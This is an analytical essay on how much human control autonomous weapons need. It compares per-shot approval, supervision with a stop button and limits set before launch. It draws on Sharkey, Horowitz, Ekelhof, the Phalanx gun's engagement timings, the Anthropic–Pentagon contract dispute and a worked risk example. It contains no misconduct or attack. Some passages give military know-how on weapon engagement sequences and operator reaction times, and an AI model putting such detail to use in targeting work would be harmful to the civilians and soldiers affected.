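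The second premise is the weak point, since it is partly a prediction about technology. Sharkey (2016) argued in *Staying in the loop* that, for the foreseeable future, nobody could guarantee that autonomous weapons would fully comply with the law, except perhaps in very narrow circumstances. Such a claim needs rechecking as machines improve. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) also argues that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are often exhausted and frightened, and they misidentify people too.

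Supporters of approval can reply that the law places these duties on people, who may not hand them to a device, however accurate. This argument depends less on the state of technology, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A commander who has studied a column of tanks can judge an attack on the whole column without approving each shot. The laws of war are therefore a better argument for human judgement about each attack than for human approval of each shot.

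### Human dignity

Suppose a machine could apply the laws of war more accurately than any soldier. Many opponents would still object to letting it choose whom to kill, for the following reason:

1. Everyone, including an enemy soldier, has a right to be treated as a person and not as an object.
2. Killing someone is compatible with this right only if somebody recognises that the target is a person, judges that the killing is justified, and could choose to hold back.
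3. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile does none of this.
4. So a human must make each decision to kill a person.

*Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related argument that people can make violence too systematic. Systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and the paper raises the concern that autonomous weapons would extend this way of killing.

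An obvious objection is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. Gunners who shell a map reference don't consider each person there. Heller adds that the moral case against autonomous weapons wrongly treats the machine as "deciding" to kill in the way a human does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the moral case doesn't depend on this, because the problem is that a machine takes over a role that people had understood to require human judgement.

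This reply only partly succeeds, because a person also decides to launch an autonomous drone. The drone seems to differ from artillery only in degree, depending on how much that person knows about who will die. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area or for a long time. It gives no reason to object to the Phalanx shooting down an incoming missile, because the target is not a person.

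It also requires more than approval, because an officer who approves a set of coordinates without knowing who is there has not considered anyone as a person.

### Someone who can answer for the attack

The argument from responsibility is more practical:

1. When an attack wrongly kills people, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame people only for things they understood and could have refused to do.
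3. A named person who examined an attack and freely approved it meets both conditions.
4. Without such a person, there may be nobody who does.
5. So a named person should approve each attack.

In support of the fourth premise, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are opaque and unpredictable, which would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable. But it's disputed whether this creates a responsibility gap, because it might still be fair to blame the commander who launched the weapon.

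Human approval of each action gives investigators a name and a particular decision to examine. But if the officer who approved the action had no way to check what the machine proposed, investigators may focus on the wrong person, and the officer's signature mainly helps the people who designed and bought the system escape blame.

### What makes approval more than a click

Sharkey has long worried that officials could fulfill a promise of human control with very little human involvement. He warned in ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* that "in the loop" might mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack. In his 2018 guidelines, he assesses each level of the five-level scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted and considers at most two acceptable.

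| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has limited time to veto an attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

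Level 3 fits the standard definition of a human in the loop, which is the usual minimum for human control. Sharkey, one of the best-known advocates of human control, rejects that minimum because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

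This is a good reason to distrust quick approvals, but a total ban on level 3 seems too strict, because how carefully the officer deliberates probably matters more than the number of options. An officer with two days and separate intelligence could examine a program's single suggestion more carefully than a rushed officer examines a list of five. Sharkey himself notes that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list.

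Sharkey lists five necessary conditions for meaningful control. The person must know the situation in the target area, be able to notice and respond to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The person also needs evidence that is independent of the program. If the only evidence for a target is the program's own image with a box drawn around a truck, the person can confirm little more than that there is a truck.

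The argument from responsibility adds the requirements that the reviewer be competent and free to refuse. A competent reviewer knows the law and the kinds of mistake the system tends to make. A "reject" button isn't enough to make a reviewer free to refuse, because if officers have to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, most will soon learn to approve.

### A soldier's argument from a wrong decision

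In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos argues for human judgement from his own experience of getting it wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

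Ramos concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill but not make it. He thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But soldiers in close ground combat have to interpret what they see. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In Ramos's view, AI can calculate probabilities but cannot judge, and more data or computing power won't fix this.

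The story supports only part of this conclusion. It is good evidence that soldiers need better information, since a well-equipped human with elite troops still made a terrible mistake. But by itself it doesn't show that humans decide better than machines, and a supporter of autonomous weapons could easily use it to argue the opposite. To settle that question, one would want to compare how often people and machines make mistakes in the same situations, which a single firefight doesn't allow.

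But the story doesn't show that a machine would have done better either. The reports all agreed, so a program using them might well have fired too. The reports may also have been less independent than they looked. Soldiers who had heard that the enemy was closing in would have expected to see enemies, and that could have affected how they interpreted movement on the ridge. If so, a second human approval based on the same reports would have added little.

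The story best supports the argument from responsibility, because everyone knew at once whose decision it was. Ramos's claim that machines should never make the decision in close combat rests on his separate view that AI cannot judge. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

### Why nuclear weapons are an exception

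Directive 3000.09 doesn't promise a human in the loop, but US nuclear policy has. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was looser because it did not define control, and neither commitment was a treaty.

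It is unclear whether the American promise still stands. The previous administration made it, and the Trump administration has been rewriting nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (August 2026) reported on the new guidance. Unless that guidance repeats the 2022 wording, the promise is best treated as a past policy that the current government may or may not keep.

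Human approval is easier to defend for nuclear launches than for most weapons. Launch decisions are extremely rare, so the person making them won't be overwhelmed by requests. A mistaken launch could also kill millions, while waiting need not prevent retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the 2022 review, acknowledges in *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* that the review describes US forces as able to withstand a first attack. The president could therefore wait until after the missiles hit to decide, whereas a ship's crew must decide whether to shoot down a missile before it hits.

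The nuclear case still has problems with time and information. According to the same article, a president could have about ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), existing warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could come to process, verify and present more of that information. A president who keeps the final decision may have no independent way to check it.

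### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over human control became a commercial dispute in early 2026. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

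Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. But he supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

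Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's side in a podcast, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the directive's senior reviewers. He described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which a human operator might not be able to pick out by eye. He argued that an autonomous response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones to protect sleeping soldiers.

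Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he rejected this approach because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. In a post quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He added that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

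Michael has a fair point that a supplier's case-by-case permission is a poor basis for military planning. But his missile and laser examples involve shooting at incoming weapons, which Ramos and defenders of human dignity could largely accept. The examples don't justify letting a machine choose people to kill in a city. The directive doesn't ban that, so "all lawful uses" might cover it. Parnell's assurance described what the Pentagon wanted at the time, whereas Anthropic was asking for a limit in the contract.

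When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August the California court set aside a designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that a supplier might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the military needs. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

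On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether a human must approve an attack. Michael says that Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

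### "Not yet" and "never"

Human Rights Watch called Anthropic's restrictions ethical red lines and cited the dispute in its campaign for a treaty. Both organisations opposed the same weapons in February 2026, but Amodei's main argument would not support a permanent ban.

Amodei's claim was mostly about the reliability of particular systems at a particular time. Engineers can test it, and it may hold for a drone searching a town but not for a laser defending a base. If a later model made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers in realistic tests, this objection to using it would largely disappear. Amodei's offer of joint research makes sense only if he thought that could happen.

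No test result could refute the claim that a human must always decide. The strongest argument for it is the dignity argument, which would still apply to a machine that never misidentified anyone. The argument from the laws of war also supports it if the law reserves the judgement for people. If the problem is that today's machines judge badly, that argument supports requiring human approval only until machines judge well enough.

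Amodei also worries about power, a concern that better accuracy would not remove. In an interview clip broadcast by WBUR (2026), he raised the problem of a large drone army with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and a drone army might remove that check on whoever commands it. Requiring human approval of each attack would be one way to restore the check, provided the approvers were free to refuse. Courts, legislatures or a requirement for several people to authorise a deployment might also help, without anyone approving each attack.

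## The case for supervision with the power to stop

Requiring a person to approve each attack works only if that person has time to decide. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to deal with an incoming missile, and several missiles may arrive together. Supporters of on-the-loop control argue that in such cases the weapon should fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Supporters' best argument is about what happens when the operator does nothing. If a ship's defensive gun needs approval to fire, a slow or confused operator leaves the ship undefended. Under supervision, the gun fires unless the operator stops it, so doing nothing is a mistake only if the approaching object is harmless. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed, so that mistake should be much rarer than leaving the ship undefended. The supervisor can also still stop the gun, which nobody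 could do if it ran unsupervised.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) write in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it is "physically impossible" for people to approve every shot against some attacks and still defend themselves effectively. A strict approval rule would also outlaw weapons that navies have relied on for decades. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) points out that such a rule would effectively ban the Phalanx gun and C-RAM, its land-based version.

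### What the operator decides and what Phalanx decides

The first Phalanx gun went to sea in 1980 on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). In standby it does not fire. In manual mode, it finds and tracks a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires, which puts a person in the loop. In automatic mode it fires by itself, and the operator is on the loop, able to stop it.

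Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that a person normally controls a last-ditch gun like Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, assumes instead that such guns normally run with a human on the loop, but it concedes that information is scarce. Horowitz is probably the better guide to American practice, since his Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, but other navies may operate these guns differently.

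NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives the distances at which Phalanx acts in automatic mode. The times below are for a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, assuming the distances are in nautical miles.

1. At about 10 miles, 62 seconds from impact, the search radar picks up the missile and the software begins to track it.
2. The software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. It ignores anything that fails one of these tests.
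3. At about 5 miles, with 31 seconds left, a second radar locks on.
4. At about 2 miles, with 12 seconds left, the gun opens fire. The radar follows both the bullets and the missile, and the software corrects the aim.
5. The gun stops when the missile vanishes from the radar or breaks up. It then turns to the next threat, and it can process up to six at a time.

In automatic mode, the operator sets the gun to shoot down anything that approaches the ship in a certain way, without choosing individual targets, and can adjust the speed limits by hand. The software determines which objects fit, which to fire at first, and when to start and stop firing.

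The software's tests are crude. Phalanx does not recognise the identification signals of friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet heading for the ship at the right speed could pass all three tests. Whoever switches the gun to automatic has to know what else is in the sky. But leaving automatic mode off is dangerous too. The USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby when Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987 and killed 37 sailors.

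Larger air defences also have both modes. According to SIPRI, the choice of mode for Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the threat and the circumstances. The US Navy's Aegis system can attack as well as defend, but crews use its fully automatic mode only to defend themselves against anti-ship cruise missiles.

### How much time there is

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 km away. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 20 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the gun has to fire before the missile arrives. If the gun must open fire by the time the missile is 3.7 km (2 nautical miles) away, the crew has about 54 seconds to decide in the first case and 16 in the second.

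The table divides this time among missiles that appear together, assuming that one operator considers them one after another.

| Missiles | Seconds for each decision at 300 m/s | Seconds for each decision at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 16 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |

The case for automatic mode is weak against one slow missile, because 54 seconds is long enough for an operator to look at a radar track and press a button. It is much stronger against six fast missiles, since nobody can check much in three seconds. A ship could add operators, or let one operator approve firing at all six missiles at once. But approving all six at a glance because they are heading towards the ship differs little from switching to automatic mode.

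The same figures apply to a supervisor. An operator with three seconds to approve a shot would have about three seconds to veto it, and under supervision the gun fires if the time runs out.

A case from the Red Sea shows how little time a crew can have to respond. On 30 January 2024, Houthi fighters in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down with no injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the region. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that the ship had used its Phalanx close-in gun. At 300 metres a second, a missile would cover that last nautical mile in about six seconds. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reported that US destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, which at the same speed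 would leave over 40 seconds.

A defence official would not explain why the destroyer's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. None of these accounts gives the mode Phalanx was in, and there was only one missile. The incident is good evidence that a ship may need a last line of defence that works within seconds, but it doesn't show that an operator in manual mode would have been too slow.

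Tank crews can have far less time. Active protection systems shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a vehicle. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one fired from 10 metres. No person can approve or veto a shot at that speed, so the crew can supervise the system only by switching it off.

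### What a stop button is worth

Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that a supervisor may be unable to intervene before a wrong engagement happens, but the supervisor can still prevent the next one. How much this is worth depends on the harm a single mistake can do. Stopping a faulty gun after its first burst solves most of the problem if it was shooting at birds, but does little good if it has already shot down an airliner.

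According to The Strategist, supervision makes meaningful human control possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the people watching may be distracted, overwhelmed with data or dead. This is a fair objection to treating a stop button as proof of control, but a less persuasive argument for requiring approval on a ship under attack, where an operator's death would also prevent approval.

### How many countries have such defences

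In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences with a human-supervised automatic mode, including air defences for ships and bases and active protection for vehicles. SIPRI's survey two years later found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, 63 of which had deployed more than one type.

SIPRI's count, made two years later, is about three times the 2015 figure because it used a broader category, which included any automatic air defence and went back to a Soviet missile system from 1957. The 2015 figure is now mainly of historical interest, and there seems to be no newer count that uses the same definition. Both counts leave little doubt that letting a machine fire in defence is ordinary military practice.

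### Why these are favourable cases

PAX, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, accepts in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that air defences such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. Supervision alone can't explain this difference if supervisors often can't stop a particular shot. The conditions in which crews use these air defences probably explain it.

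Most importantly, the targets are objects, so software that shoots at missiles does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian or detect that somebody is surrendering. The threat is also well known, and a missile's path and speed are usually enough to identify it.

There are usually few civilians near a warship at sea, but there may be many on land, and the US military has adapted its weapons accordingly. According to SIPRI, the naval Phalanx can fire at small boats as well as incoming projectiles, whereas the land-based C-RAM can engage only projectiles, apparently because the risks of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target are higher on land. C-RAM's rounds also destroy themselves in the air so that live ammunition doesn't fall on the people it protects.

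The Phalanx gun defends a small area. NavWeaps puts the effective range of one common round at about 1.5 km, though the round can fly several times as far. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. A malfunction could still kill people, but it could not continue for hours or spread across a province.

Finally, the crew is beside the weapon and in danger. Scharre and Horowitz stress that people there can disable it by hand if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. The danger to the crew also makes firing easier to justify as self-defence. But it can weaken supervision, because frightened people may be slow to switch off the weapon protecting them.

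Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* similarly describes older defensive weapons as systems that often stayed in one place, had their operator nearby and attacked only fixed types of target. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence depends on some of the same conditions.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, meets some of these conditions but not the first, because it is designed to shoot people. It can guard a fixed site, and its maker, DODAAM, originally intended it to work fully autonomously. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop modes. According to the company, all the gun's users at the time had chosen the in-the-loop mode, in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

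These buyers could have had supervision but chose approval. Their choice suggests that even armed forces see a difference between shooting at missiles and shooting at people, although a person walking towards a fence also leaves much more time to decide than a missile does.

Newer defences may not fully meet these conditions. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Guardian 3, an interceptor that launches as soon as the system detects a threat. Its targets are still machines, but it flies out to meet them, so an accident could happen much further from the people it protects.

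### Moving the model to attack drones

The case for supervision is weaker for drones that search for targets. One example is Anduril's Altius, which the company has promoted as autonomous. When Anduril announced the armed versions in 2022, it claimed that one operator could control several drones and that they had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" (Aviation Week, *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*). The larger version, the Altius-700M, has a range of about 290 km (Roaten, 2026, *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*).

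First, the operator of an attack drone usually has more time than a ship's crew defending against missiles. A drone that can circle above a road can often wait while somebody studies the picture. If the operator takes a minute too long, the target may escape, but usually no missile is about to hit the operator. One person may still have to watch too many drones, but the attacker can launch fewer or assign more people to them, whereas a ship's crew can't choose how many missiles the enemy fires.

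Letting a weapon fire when its supervisor does nothing is also more dangerous with an attack drone than with a ship's defensive gun. If the gun's supervisor is too slow, the gun still protects the people on board, but if the drone's supervisor is too slow, the drone carries out an attack that nobody has approved, perhaps on a vehicle it has misidentified in a place full of civilians.

The supervisor of a distant drone also depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams it and the drone carries on, the person is out of the loop, whatever the manufacturer claims. According to SIPRI, Israel's Trophy active protection system, when mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, shuts down if it loses contact with its operator. An attack drone could do the same, but then jamming would defeat it, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones.

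Operators reportedly approve each Altius strike, despite the "on the loop" marketing that Just Security describes. Trae Stephens, one of Anduril's founders, described a similar arrangement in Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), in which the operator sees what the drone is pursuing and then switches the drone from surveillance to attack. Stephens wanted "a human in the loop on these decisions" so that someone would be responsible for any decision that could kill.

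These descriptions come largely from people who sell the drone, so they are weak evidence of what happens in combat. But they can all be true of the same hardware, because the operator's position depends on an army's settings, orders and training.

That lets armies be more cautious than their technology requires, as they reportedly are with Altius. It also means a commander might put the operator on the loop without buying a new drone or telling anyone outside the army. Commanders would be most tempted to do this when jamming kept the operator from approving strikes, but the jamming would also keep the operator from stopping them.

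## The case for control set in advance

When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, nobody can approve its strikes or stop them. The limits people set before launch still apply, because the drone carries them in its software. Supporters of over-the-loop control argue that the most important decisions come before launch anyway. Commanders decide whether to attack, what kind of target, where, for how long and under what rules. They can take hours or days and consult maps, intelligence reports and a lawyer, while the operator of a ship's gun may have three seconds to decide.

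Armies have long relied on control of this kind. Nobody can steer an unguided artillery shell after firing it, or call it back if a bus turns onto the road below. Yet most people would agree that armies control their artillery, because they choose the coordinates, the type of shell and the moment to fire.

The comparison with artillery is limited, because a shell lands roughly where somebody aimed it, while a drone that hunts for tanks selects its own target. Artillery shows that control can reasonably end at launch, but not that a commander can manage without knowing what the weapon will hit. Whoever launches the drone is in effect approving every strike it might make. A person could consider all the possible strikes beforehand if the drone will search a small, empty valley for ten minutes, but not if it will search a whole province for a week.

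If jamming also keeps the commander from recalling the drone or changing its limits, everything depends on how good those limits were.

### Horowitz's argument against loop language

In War on the Rocks in May 2025, Horowitz argued that the Pentagon should stop talking about humans in, on or out of the loop. The phrases suggest that somebody watches a weapon throughout the fight, which isn't true even of ordinary guided missiles. He gives a similar reason for the US government's opposition to the phrase "meaningful human control".

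Horowitz also thinks that officials and their audiences often have different loops in mind. In the tactical loop, a person might choose or approve each target. In the operational loop, a person authorises lethal force, approves the mission and sends out the forces. Horowitz points out that somebody always does this, so a general who promises a human in the loop may mean only the operational loop. He would rather officials talked about human responsibility and human judgement. He uses "judgement" to mean an informed decision to use force, made beforehand by somebody accountable for it.

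Providence adds that people who use loop language start with the machine's task and then look for a place to put the human. It proposes defining the human's task first and then asking where a machine could help.

Horowitz is right that the phrases mislead people, but his replacement could be just as empty, since he says himself that somebody is responsible for the use of every weapon. The important word in his standard is "informed", and his three hypothetical weapons show how much harder that standard can be for a commander to meet.

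In one scenario, fighter aircraft meet the enemy where nobody can communicate with a missile in flight, so nobody can overrule it after launch. A commander has already authorised force, and an operator launches the missile. It turns on its seeker, uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for a target and steers into it. Horowitz sees little difference between this missile and existing radar-guided missiles such as the AMRAAM, except that its seeker is smarter.

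That is persuasive if the operator first picks out a particular aircraft, as an AMRAAM pilot does. The new missile might even be safer, since better software could reject the wrong aircraft. But Horowitz doesn't mention that step, and without it the missile chooses its own target. Even without it, each launch leads to at most one strike, soon after launch and within the missile's range.

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft" to fly with crewed ones, whose pilots would still oversee the use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into an active war zone to attack enemy bombers. These aircraft would identify the bombers and launch missiles at them on their own.

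This is harder because nobody decides to launch each missile. In the first case, an operator made a second judgement shortly before the strike, with some idea of what was happening nearby. Here the commander has to make one judgement for the whole mission, perhaps hours ahead and covering several strikes. Horowitz relies on rigorous testing to show that the software can recognise the right aircraft. It also helps that bombers are large, distinctive and always military. But airliners are large too, so the commander would need to know whether any were still crossing the area.

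Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest autonomous weapons to build and test, because it could meet so many different targets and circumstances. A weapon that hunts bombers would mostly meet aircraft, but a tank might meet farm vehicles, families leaving a village or soldiers trying to surrender, sometimes on the same road. Its commander could foresee much less of what it would encounter, and no test programme could cover every situation.

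Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower set of missions, unless AI improves substantially. This is a large concession, because it means authorisation in advance is sometimes not enough. Better software since May 2025 may have slightly widened what a tank can be authorised to do in advance, but a commander still can't use it to find out beforehand who will be on the road.

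### Most of the judgement happens before take-off

Merel Ekelhof reached a related conclusion by studying how air forces choose and attack targets. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) argued that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in an attack. The research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on watching military exercises.

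Ekelhof described a typical mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that doesn't state the organisation's own position. In the example, an F-16 pilot has to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of the likely collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound but typically can't see it through the cloud. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is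 lawful during the flight, and may not be able to see afterwards what the bomb hit.

This pilot is in the loop by the usual definition, because no bomb falls until somebody presses the switch. But other people had already made most of the judgements that determine whether the attack is lawful. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and thinks the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. A rule focused on the switch would protect the role of someone who knows rather little about the target.

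Some supporters of meaningful human control accept part of this. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by a writer who helped develop the concept, describes human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

But the F-16 mission is a favourable example for control in advance, because somebody had studied that particular compound before the pilot took off. When a drone searches an area for any tank, it may hit a vehicle that nobody in the organisation has looked at. Dozens of people may have contributed to the mission without any of them choosing that vehicle. Ekelhof shows that the last person in the chain needn't be the one who controls an attack, but somebody earlier must then know enough about the target.

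### When a request for approval comes too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, go further and argue that final approval can be the wrong place for human control even when there is time for it. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they point out that software may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time a person decides whether to approve a strike. Suppose it has moved every drone to the east side of a town and ranked forty vehicles, and an officer must now decide whether to attack the first. The officer can refuse, but can no longer choose to watch the west side instead. Requiring approval for each earlier step would solve this, but it would also remove most of the speed that made the software attractive.

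Their alternative, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), builds the commander's intent into the software. Engineers would translate that intent into constraints, which rule actions out, and weights, which make some actions more likely than others. These would shape every step the software takes, including the initial choice of where to send the drones.

Annett and Giordano describe this with an idea from signal processing, treating the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that should change slowly, such as the mission's goal and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions, much as a stereo equaliser can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. The result, S(*f*), is the system's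 actual behaviour.

The argument about late approval is good, but the mathematics adds little to it so far. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a military decision, and they use S(*f*) for the system's behaviour in one place and for supervisory constraints in another. A filter is also a poor model for a prohibition, because it would only reduce the tendency to attack ambulances, and the commander wants no attacks on ambulances at all. The constraints would have to prohibit those attacks, and such constraints are already familiar from ordinary orders and rules of engagement.

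The proposal still keeps a role for human approval. An earlier version, in Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* (2026), required human-in-the-loop checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and auditable decision logs. *Losing the Loop* also warned that moving human authority into design and policy removes deliberation at the moment of action. SYNTHComm is therefore best understood as over-the-loop control for routine steps, with a person in the loop for the most dangerous ones.

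### The limits a commander can set

A commander can use several instruments to control a weapon in advance, and each leaves a different gap.

| Instrument | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The objects the weapon may attack | It mistakes something else for a target |
| Geography | Where it may search and strike | Civilians are inside the area |
| Duration | How out of date the commander's information can become | The situation changes within minutes |
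| Number of engagements | The total number of strikes | The first strike is wrong |
| Abort conditions | The circumstances in which it may continue | Its sensors miss the reason to stop |
| Testing | Uncertainty about how it will behave | The enemy does something the testers didn't try |
| Review after the mission | How long a fault can go on unnoticed | The harm has already happened |

Most of these limits appear in the *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The draft also calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission limits without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. The other limits depend on this one, because they would do little to constrain a weapon whose software could change them.

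An example shows how the limits work together. Suppose a drone is searching 60 square kilometres for rocket launchers, there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and tests suggest that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher. If the software examines *N* civilian vehicles with an error rate of *p*, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Here *N* is 120, so the chance is about 45%.

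Cutting the area to 15 square kilometres leaves 30 vehicles and a 14% chance of a mistake. If most civilians have also left and only six vehicles remain, the chance falls to 3%. With all 120 vehicles in the original area, software ten times more accurate would still have about a 6% chance of a mistake. In this example, choosing a small and nearly empty area reduces the risk more than a tenfold improvement in the software.

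The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but if the software mistakes one farm truck for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every truck of that model. Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage from a repeated mistake.

### What the Red Cross wants

Critics of autonomous weapons want many of the same limits. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

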